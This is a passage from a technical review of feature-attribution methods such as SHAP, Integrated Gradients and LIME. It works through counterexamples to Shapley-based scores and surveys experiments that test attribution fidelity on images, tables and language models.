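x₂: ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

The feature that determines the output receives zero attribution, and the other feature receives all of it. The marginal and conditional rules agree here because the features are independent, so switching rules would not help.

Comparing the case with one reference at a time shows where the zero comes from:

| Reference | Output at the reference | x₁'s score | x₂'s score |
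|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Setting x₁ to 1 raises the output compared with (0,0) and lowers it compared with (0,1), and the two effects cancel. The credit for x₂ comes entirely from the first row. On the way from (0,0) to (1,1), switching x₂ raises the output from −1/2 to 3/2, but only if x₂ is switched before x₁.

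Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a general version in which the two outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The scores are then 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. If α is 100, x₂ scores 100, although changing x₂ still cannot move the output from 1 in the explained case.

The same thing can happen in a more natural-sounding model. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) describes a hypothetical college's model for predicting how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, unless they study arts, in which case it predicts 4 for those from non-urban households and 7 for those from urban ones. For an urban honours student in the sciences, the scores are 0 for honours, 1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for science. If the model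 instead predicts 2 and 3 for those arts students, the score for honours rises to 5/18 and becomes the largest of the three, even though the predictions for honours students and science students have not changed.

These models have only a few possible outputs, but the same problem can occur in a continuous model. Létoffé and colleagues construct one whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. At (1,1) its scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, although again only a change in x₁ can noticeably alter the output.

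### Relevance in the logical sense

"x₁ alone fixes the output" has an exact meaning in logic. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at the case's values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. At (1,1) the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

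Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. An applicant who wants a different decision therefore never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading whenever an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score or a relevant one has a score of zero. This definition is broad enough to cover scores that few readers would find misleading. For example, the landlord's tool requires both a job and a clean record, so a bad record alone guarantees rejection. For a person with a job and a bad record, the job is therefore irrelevant, but under the uniform reference its score is 1/8, and the record's is −3/8. The 1/8 reflects the fact that the tool accepts people with jobs more often than people without.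 A score of zero for the feature that decides the outcome is much more misleading.

The group's remedy keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature model, the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Marques-Silva and colleagues took the idea from the study of voting power, where a voter's power depends on how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its score is always zero.

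The corrected scores can't be negative, so they never show that a feature counted against the result. They also don't distinguish the landlord who requires both a job and a clean record from the one who accepts either, because a person with both features gets 1/2 and 1/2 under each rule. Sufficiency allows no exceptions, so if x₁ fixed the output for all but one of a million possible inputs, it would not be sufficient by itself. For models with numerical outputs, someone also has to decide how small a change counts as no change.

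Computing the scores can be slow, because it requires checking, for each subset of features, that no input breaks the guarantee. The check is fast for some models, such as decision trees, and slow for complex ones. Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for exact corrected scores, even when the check is fast. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* identifies families of classifiers for which its own new scores are tractable, so the two papers may define the scores differently.

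The group's software, nuSHAP, avoids most of this computation. It samples random orders of the features and checks each guarantee only against a table of recorded inputs and outputs. With n rows and m features, one check takes at most about m × n steps. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average, while the SHAP package took 281.

However, a guarantee over a table is weaker than one over all possible inputs. If nobody else in the lender's data earns exactly £22,000, the applicant's income looks sufficient for the refusal because no row contradicts it. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat nearby values as equal, so the scores also depend on what counts as nearby.

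Létoffé and colleagues compared the two programs' rankings on eleven data sets, scoring the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1. The mean overlap was 0.84 for iris data with four features, 0.37 for census data with 14, and 0 for the digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result for the small data sets. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the programs measure different things.

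### One coin in two columns

Redundant features raise a different problem, because people disagree about the right answer. Suppose x₁ records the toss of a fair coin, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model returns x₁ without using x₂. For the case (1,1), the output is 1, while the average output is 1/2.

The marginal rule draws x₁ independently of x₂, so knowing only x₂ leaves the average at 1/2. The scores are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever feature comes first raises the average to 1 and the other adds nothing, which gives each feature a score of 1/4 over the two orders.

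*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes two views on whether to credit a feature when changing it would never change the output. Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical. Adler and colleagues hold that a feature can influence a model indirectly, through other features that carry the same information, and that an audit should detect this. They are concerned with cases such as redlining, where lenders used neighbourhoods as a substitute for race.

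The disagreement matters when x₂ is a protected trait, such as ethnicity, and x₁ is a neighbourhood code that matches it exactly. The marginal score of zero correctly shows that editing the trait on the form would not change the model's output. But the model still gives a 1 to everyone in one group and a 0 to everyone in the other, so a firm would be badly wrong to present the zero score as evidence of equal outcomes. The conditional score of 1/4 reflects the link between the trait and the neighbourhood code, but it is not evidence that the model received the trait.

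Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, point out that fairness criteria differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of the trait, and this model fails it completely. Counterfactual fairness requires that the output would stay the same if the trait had been different. Whether the model passes depends on whether ethnicity affects where people live, and neither pair of scores can show that.

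The size of a conditional score is also easy to manipulate. If the data contained ten identical columns instead of two, each would score 1/20, so a firm could lower the trait's score by adding redundant columns. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function can disagree because one includes a redundant feature and the other omits it.

Copying one feature can also change the scores of other features. With the uniform reference, job and rental record each score 3/8 in the landlord's classifier. If the form lists the rental record twice, the job's conditional score rises to 5/12 and each copy of the record scores 1/6. The record's total falls to 1/3, although every applicant gets the same decision as before.

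One solution, proposed by Frye and colleagues, is to consider only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If ethnicity influences neighbourhood, ethnicity gets the full 1/2 and neighbourhood gets 0. If the influence ran the other way, the scores would swap. This determines how to divide the 1/2, but Kumar and colleagues consider its heavy dependence on prior causal knowledge a serious limitation.

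*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the Shapley average with a minimum to help choose which features to keep. A feature scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one group of other features. In the coin example, both columns would score zero under the conditional rule, because each is redundant once the other is known. Dropping both would lose all the information. The paper's guarantees don't cover this case, because they rest on an assumption about the data that exact copies violate.

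The same dispute affects the corrected scores, which depend on which inputs are considered. Over all four conceivable inputs, only x₁ is sufficient, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Over a table of real cases that contains only (0,0) and (1,1), either feature is sufficient on its own, so each scores 1/2.

### Inputs that could not occur

In the coin example, the marginal rule has to run the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur because the copy always matches the original. Suppose a second model agrees with the first on the cases that can occur, returning 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), but returns 100 at (1,0) and 0 at (0,1). At (1,1), the second model's marginal scores are 25.25 for x₁ and −24.75 for x₂. The conditional scores there are 1/4 for each feature in both models.

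The problem can arise in ordinary data preparation. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an analyst who adds a third feature equal to the product of the first two. To find the marginal value of the first two features, the software fills in the third from other cases, so it almost never equals their product. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still enter the scores.

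An engineer may still want to know that the model returns 100 at (1,0), in case a typing error or a faulty sensor makes the two columns differ. But averaging that output into the explanation of an ordinary case is a poor way to report it.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also improve a prediction without having any relation of its own to the outcome. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading follows

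glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, and 15 per cent of patients have it. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What people eat that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but a classifier needs to know it to interpret the reading. For a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66 per cent after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate and 0.3 per cent after one with 100, because the larger breakfast accounts for most of the reading.

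For the patient with the larger breakfast, the glucose reading alone raises the probability from 15 to 37 per cent, and adding the breakfast lowers it to 0.3 per cent. The breakfast alone leaves it at 15 per cent. If a classifier returns the true probabilities, the conditional Shapley scores are therefore about −18 percentage points for the breakfast and +4 for the glucose.

The −18 is a fair description of the classifier, which lowers its estimate when given the breakfast data. It would be absurd as medical advice, because it suggests that eating more carbohydrates protects against diabetes. The mistake would be harder to spot in another of Martin and Haufe's artificial examples, where a high body mass index went with a higher risk of diabetes. Its Shapley scores pointed towards a lower risk because the calculation also included two blood-sugar measurements that body mass affects.

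Readable models have the same problem. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, and another records only the interference. The best prediction of the signal is the first reading minus the second, so the second sensor gets a weight of −1 although its readings are unrelated to the signal. Features like the second sensor are called suppressors. Martin and Haufe report that Haufe and colleagues pointed out this problem with linear model weights in 2014. They also report that Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that many popular attribution methods assign importance to suppressors.

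Some of this earlier work proposes scoring each feature by its own relation to the outcome, ignoring the others. The breakfast would then score zero. But Raskutti and colleagues show that a feature that is irrelevant alone can be essential in combination, using an outcome that is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, so both would score zero, although together they determine it.

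Martin and Haufe's own solution, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand. A glucose reading forced to 135 would carry no information about diabetes, so there would be nothing for the breakfast to explain away. The breakfast's score becomes zero, and the glucose keeps its +4. But these scores sum to +4 for a patient whose estimate is almost 15 points below the average. The method lacks completeness, so it can't account for this patient's result, though it may suit a researcher looking for risk factors. It also requires new models for every subset of features and a diagram of what causes what, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge is usually hard to obtain.

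### Five ways to be unimportant

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish five meanings of "this feature has no importance". The copied coin and the breakfast differ on four of them. In the table, we assume that the outcome in the coin example is the coin itself, and that altering the copy would not alter the coin.

| Kind | The feature has no importance if | Copied coin | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
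| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | True | False |
| Marginal | It is unrelated to the outcome when taken alone | False | True |
| Conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | True | False |
| Risk | The best possible predictions are as good without it | True | False |
| Causal | Changing it would not change the outcome | True | True |

A score of zero cannot represent all five kinds of unimportance. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that people should compare methods as rival estimates of one quantity only when the methods are meant to detect the same kind. This undercuts some criticism of SHAP and some of its uses. Martin and Haufe want zero to mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, while the Marques-Silva group wants it to mean that a feature is irrelevant to the output, and no score for the breakfast could meet both requirements.

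### The case for the scores

Kumar and colleagues criticise Shapley scores, but they also state the question the scores answer, which is why the model returned this output rather than its average. In the two-feature model, the scores explain why the output is 1 when the average is 3/4. Zero is a correct score for x₁ for that question, because its effects in the two directions cancel. One weakness of this defence is that the average may not be a result anyone would expect, as in this model, where no input gives 3/4.

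Huang and Marques-Silva accept that two measures of importance can differ without either being wrong, but they maintain that an irrelevant feature should get no importance and a relevant one should get some. *Explainability is Not a Game* also cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who brought Shapley values to this field and interpreted a score of zero to mean that a feature makes no contribution. The counterexamples refute that interpretation, though no one disputes the arithmetic of the scores.

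A user can also bring SHAP closer to the logical question by having it explain whether the output is still 1, rather than the number the model returns. The output is still 1 exactly when x₁ is 1, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. For the college student, honours scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0. This only partly fixes the problem, because the landlord's applicant with a job and a bad record would still have a nonzero score for the job. But it does show that the most striking counterexamples depend on the size of outputs that the model could not return for the explained case unless the deciding feature changed.

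In other small examples, Shapley scores agree with common sense. Kumar and colleagues borrow one from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing the credit among the three conditions. But if the reference is a beetle with none of the conditions, the Shapley scores are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so they also favor temperature.

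The counterexamples have had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) states that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected it, and refers readers to the public reviews. The rejection does not affect whether the calculations are correct, which anyone can check by hand. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its wide use and its contributions to discoveries in science and business. They reply, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigour, but successful uses would be some evidence that the worst cases are uncommon.

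It is still unclear how common mismatches between scores and relevance are. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports a check of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features for eight kinds of mismatch. The most frequent kind occurred in more than 99 per cent of the functions and another in 1.9 per cent. The complete reversal, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one does not, never occurred. But an arbitrary function is a poor stand-in for a trained classifier, because most such functions have no pattern to learn from examples. Huang and Marques-Silva have also examined publicly available decision trees, and the same paper reports that some of the mismatches occur there too. For the causal version of Shapley values, Raskutti and colleagues know of no work showing that cancellation is frequent in practice.

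The two-feature model gives some idea of what it takes. Call its outputs a at (0,0) and b at (0,1), and keep the output at 1 whenever x₁ is 1. The scores at (1,1) are then

x₁: (4 − a − 3b)/8

x₂: (b − a)/8

An exact zero for x₁ requires a + 3b = 4, which would be a coincidence in a trained model. It is much easier for x₂ to get the larger absolute score, which happens a quarter of the time if a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 1. This can happen only when a and b lie on opposite sides of 1, so that switching x₁ to 0 raises the output for some values of x₂ and lowers it for others.

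## Experiments on trained classifiers

We can't check an attribution for a trained neural network against a known correct answer, because finding that answer would require knowing how the network reaches its output, which is what the attribution is supposed to reveal. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two heat maps for one picture of a bird. If a map highlights something odd, either the network relies on it or the map is wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

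Experimenters therefore need a substitute for the correct attribution. They can run the model on altered inputs, plant a feature that the model has to use, delete the highest-scoring features, or compare several methods with one another. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Some of these assess brevity or speed rather than fidelity. According to Sarpong and Commey, even the measures of fidelity are not equivalent.

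### Running the model on altered inputs

The most direct substitute is the model's own behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be useless for predicting the effect of a small change to the input. They also tested whether this happens in networks trained on real data, using five tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and the ages of abalone) and three sets of small images (digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each data set, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed and explained 20 test cases.

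To find the true answer for one feature, the researchers made 20 copies of the case and varied the feature across a window extending a tenth of its range in each direction. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average in the upper half of the window than in the lower half. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied unusually strongly across the window. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution. In the recourse test, if a feature's score was above a threshold, they predicted that raising the feature would raise the output. They repeated this for 40 thresholds.

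SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

Part of this failure arises because the recourse test uses the sign of a score to predict the direction of the slope, and the two need not match. In the loan applicant's chart, the rule "a positive bar means that raising the feature raises the risk" is right for loan amount, credit applications and years in the job, but wrong for income, credit score and existing debt. The rule is therefore no more accurate than guessing, even though all six bars are exact. Dividing each bar by the feature's signed distance from the average would give the right direction for all six.

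This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No case lies below the minimum, so in a weighted sum the score and the slope always have the same sign. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that interprets scores the way their test does. The experiment is good evidence against interpreting scores this way, but weaker evidence that they contain no useful information.

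The image results are also narrower than they look. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels at a time, while their SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels. Few people need to know what happens when a single pixel gets brighter; someone looking for a watermark, for example, cares about a whole region.

Bilodeau and colleagues did not include repeated querying, the alternative they recommend, in the comparison. It supplied the true answers, so it would have won automatically. In their set-up, querying takes 20 runs per feature, or 200 runs for a table with ten features. Their SHAP calculation used 500 subsets and 100 reference cases, which can take 50,000 runs for each case explained. Querying needs a large number of runs only when many features have to vary together.

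### Networks that have learned nothing

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

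The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative signals on their way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

The signs of Integrated Gradients scores lost any relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers became random. But the pixels with the largest absolute scores stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible. With a black reference, black pixels always score zero, so a white digit on a black background stands out even if the weights are random. A map that shows only absolute values can therefore look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned.

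Later work made these verdicts less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights, but also found that the result depends on how one draws those weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the pictures. In one experiment, each picture contained both a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to classify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on such tasks.

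Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier called HiT, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as evidence that they show what the model uses in the image. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can only rule out bad methods. A method that used the weights merely as a seed for random numbers would also pass.

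### Planted features

Planting a feature gives the experimenter a more specific answer to check attributions against. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and pairs of models so that a feature should matter more to one model than to the other. But it is hard to make sure that a model uses the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier data set in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. A network could score highly by using the background, the animal or both, so an experimenter could not tell from high accuracy which it used.

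Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether each network relied on a spurious signal. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They classed a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as normal if every such rate was below 10 per cent.

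They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. The table gives the similarity scores for the hospital tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and they regard anything above 0.75 as high. The first number in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is for networks that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
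|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal when the tag had no role. An engineer who already suspected the tag would probably take these maps as confirmation in either case. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

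Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who doesn't know about the signal and sees only pictures without it. On such pictures, the maps of affected and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. The team concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. By their own scale, though, most of these scores mean the maps differed considerably. The engineer would struggle to notice this because there is no normal network to compare with, and even two normal networks may produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues, using a different measure, that some explanation methods may be effective for finding unknown signals.

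Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment so that networks almost had to rely on the planted feature. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that the species no longer predicted the label. They altered part of every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing its brightness or hue. A network could achieve much more than 50 per cent accuracy on new pictures only by using the alteration, and 70 out of 100 networks exceeded 95 per cent.

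For those 70 networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture. An even spread would have put 40 per cent there. The methods were also better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. LIME, for instance, can easily cover up a watermark but can't easily create one.

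A target of 100 per cent is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the alteration decides the class, but the bird could still move the score from 0.93 to 0.97, and a correct method would then assign some of the attribution to the bird. This effect is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the bird mattered by keeping the original label with probability r. Suppose a network reaches 100 per cent accuracy with the alteration available and 50 per cent with no information. With the bird alone, its accuracy is at most r. If we treat accuracy as the value to divide, the alteration's Shapley value is at least

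½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − r)

and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r. When r is 0.7, the alteration should therefore get at least 80 per cent. Only for watermarks did SHAP's attribution clearly fall as r rose. But this standard divides a network's accuracy over many pictures, whereas SHAP divides its output for one picture, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error in SHAP.

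They recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model. The developers would train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the method highlights it. This is sensible because it tests the method on the same kind of data and network, although a method that highlights a watermark may not highlight a blur.

### Artificial tables

With a table, an experimenter can write the whole rule that produces the outcome. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this for three data sets, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In one, the outcome came from weighted sums. In the "sparse" set it came from a few curved functions and a product, and in the third mostly from products of features. Only five or six features mattered, and the rest were noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each data set and calculated the share of attribution that went to the noise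 features:

| Method | Weighted sums | Sparse | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Equal scores for all features | 75% | 75% | 70% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, had the highest rank correlation with the true scores on all three data sets. LIME was slightly better at picking the top features for weighted sums, and SHAP was ahead by 0.001 on the sparse data. LIME did badly when the rule was not a weighted sum, as its design would suggest. For products, it gave noise features almost as much of the total score as they would get if all features were scored equally.

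Like the experiment by Cickovic and Serafino, the benchmark has the weakness of scoring attributions against the rule behind the data instead of against the network. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy even though some labels were deliberately wrong. A network can memorise wrong labels by using irrelevant columns, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score worse. AGOP-IxG filters out directions in which the network's slopes are usually small, so it may be good at recovering the rule partly because it hides the network's departures from it, which matter most to someone debugging the network.

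*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic test bed so that its results are valid, but acknowledges that such settings may seem primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it. All the planted tests involve this trade-off, because giving an experimenter more control over what a model uses makes the model less like one that somebody would deploy.

### Removing the top features

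A removal test works on a model with no planted feature. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the output after the tester removes the highest-scoring features, and "sufficiency" is the drop when the tester keeps only those features. A good attribution should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

Removal tests can mislead when one feature can replace another. With the landlord who accepts either a job or a clean record, if a tester removes the job of a person who has both, the output stays at 1, so the job looks irrelevant. Removing the record next lowers the output to 0, so the record appears solely responsible. Removing them in the opposite order would reverse the results. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to removal tests in general.

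*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, scored relatively low on several removal tests despite their theoretical backing. However, a low score can occur even when the attribution is good. Covering part of a photograph with grey produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the covered part mattered.

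*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance and the model's training has prepared it for inputs changed in that way. This would make a removal test much easier to interpret. But a developer has to plan for it before training, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

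The older remedy is to retrain the model, a procedure Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Katakam's version ranks the features by their average scores over all training cases. It then replaces the top few features with their average values, in both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. A ranking is considered better if accuracy falls faster as more features are replaced.

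Retraining introduces a different error, because the new model can use features that the old one ignored. In the earlier coin example, the model uses the first column and ignores its exact copy in the second. Deleting the first column without retraining would ruin the model's predictions. After retraining, the new model would use the copy and be just as accurate as before, so ROAR would give a low importance score to the only feature the original model used. ROAR is therefore a better test of whether the remaining features can replace a deleted one than of how much the original model relied on it.

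Katakam also ran ROAR on census data about income and on credit card defaults, and the five methods were almost tied. On the income data, accuracy averaged over the removal of up to half the features ranged from 78.8 to 80.1 per cent across methods, compared with 81.5 per cent for the original network. Integrated Gradients did best on income and LIME on defaults, while AGOP-IxG came last on income. Katakam infers that all five methods find comparably important features. Alternatively, the features in these tables may overlap so much that removing some of them hardly affects accuracy, in which case the test would do little to distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

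### Agreement between methods

Comparing methods with one another needs no true answer at all. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, turned data scientists' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. Suppose a second chart for the loan applicant has income first (+5), then loan amount (+4), years in the job (−3) and credit score (+2). The original chart had loan amount, income and credit score as its top three. The two charts compare as follows:

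| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that the charts have in common | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of chosen features (here loan amount, income and credit score), from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
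| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of those features in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using datasets of criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. On news sentences, most pairs ranked fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

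Some of these measures overstate agreement when there are few features. The defendant data has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 5/7 (71 per cent) of their top five on average, so high feature agreement on this data means little. In the news sentences, the top 11 words are about a quarter of the sentence, so random rankings would share only about 25 per cent of them.

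Disagreement between methods doesn't always mean one is wrong. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with gradient × input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair estimates slopes and the second multiplies slopes by distances from a reference, so their scores can differ, even in sign, when both are correct. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, since it was at least about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

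Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) penalised the model during training whenever the gradient and Integrated Gradients gave different scores. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. It also rose from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME, even though the penalty did not involve them. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the penalty to push the network towards a linear function, for which attributions are easier to get right. If it does, the benefit comes from the simpler model, and the agreement is a by-product.

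Agreement with the classifier is a better test than agreement with another method, but the result depends on the measure. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, fitted a surrogate to classifiers that can give one item several labels, such as the topics of an email. The surrogate scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for ranking positive cases above negative ones in all 30 combinations of classifier and data set. Yet on one set of protein data, only 25 to 58 per cent of the surrogate's labels matched the classifier's. White also fitted and scored the surrogate on the same cases. On the email data, it had 1,001 features and an average of only 64 positive examples per label, so a close fit to those emails doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

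### Text classifiers and language models

Most of the experiments before 2025 used images or tables. Zhou and colleagues instead tested a text classifier's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text. Some researchers had read these weights as attributions. Zhou and colleagues labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier was more than 97 per cent accurate, which it could only have achieved by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention over 11 training runs.

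Planted features are still a useful test for newer models. *XAI-Units* (2025) applied attribution methods to two versions of a fine-tuned language model. On its main measure, where higher is better, removing one feature at a time scored 1.00 for one version and 0.08 for the other, while LIME scored 0.37 and 0.02. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice between these two methods. *XAI-Units* also repeats the warning that the path used by Integrated Gradients runs through points between words that correspond to no text.

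*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted shortcuts in a classifier of film reviews, but it also gives examples from reviews without them. In a negative review that ended "Rating: 4/10", one attribution method gave "10" a score of 0.869, the highest of any word. The classifier may have learned to rely on ratings instead of opinions. Because nobody planted this shortcut, the score only suggests that it exists. Testing this would require changing or deleting the rating and seeing whether the prediction changes.

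Removal tests need some adaptation for models that write text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives the model only the source sentences that the attribution selected, then only the remaining sentences, and uses another model to judge whether each new answer still supports the original statement. Removing the right sentences often has a limited effect because the model can produce plausible text from memory. A small drop in support may therefore mean that the attribution is wrong or that the model answered from memory.

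*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its own method, CAGE, did best in all 40 removal tests on two question-answering data sets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. Zhang, Li and colleagues and Katakam also tested their own methods and found that these did best on most of the measures they chose. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

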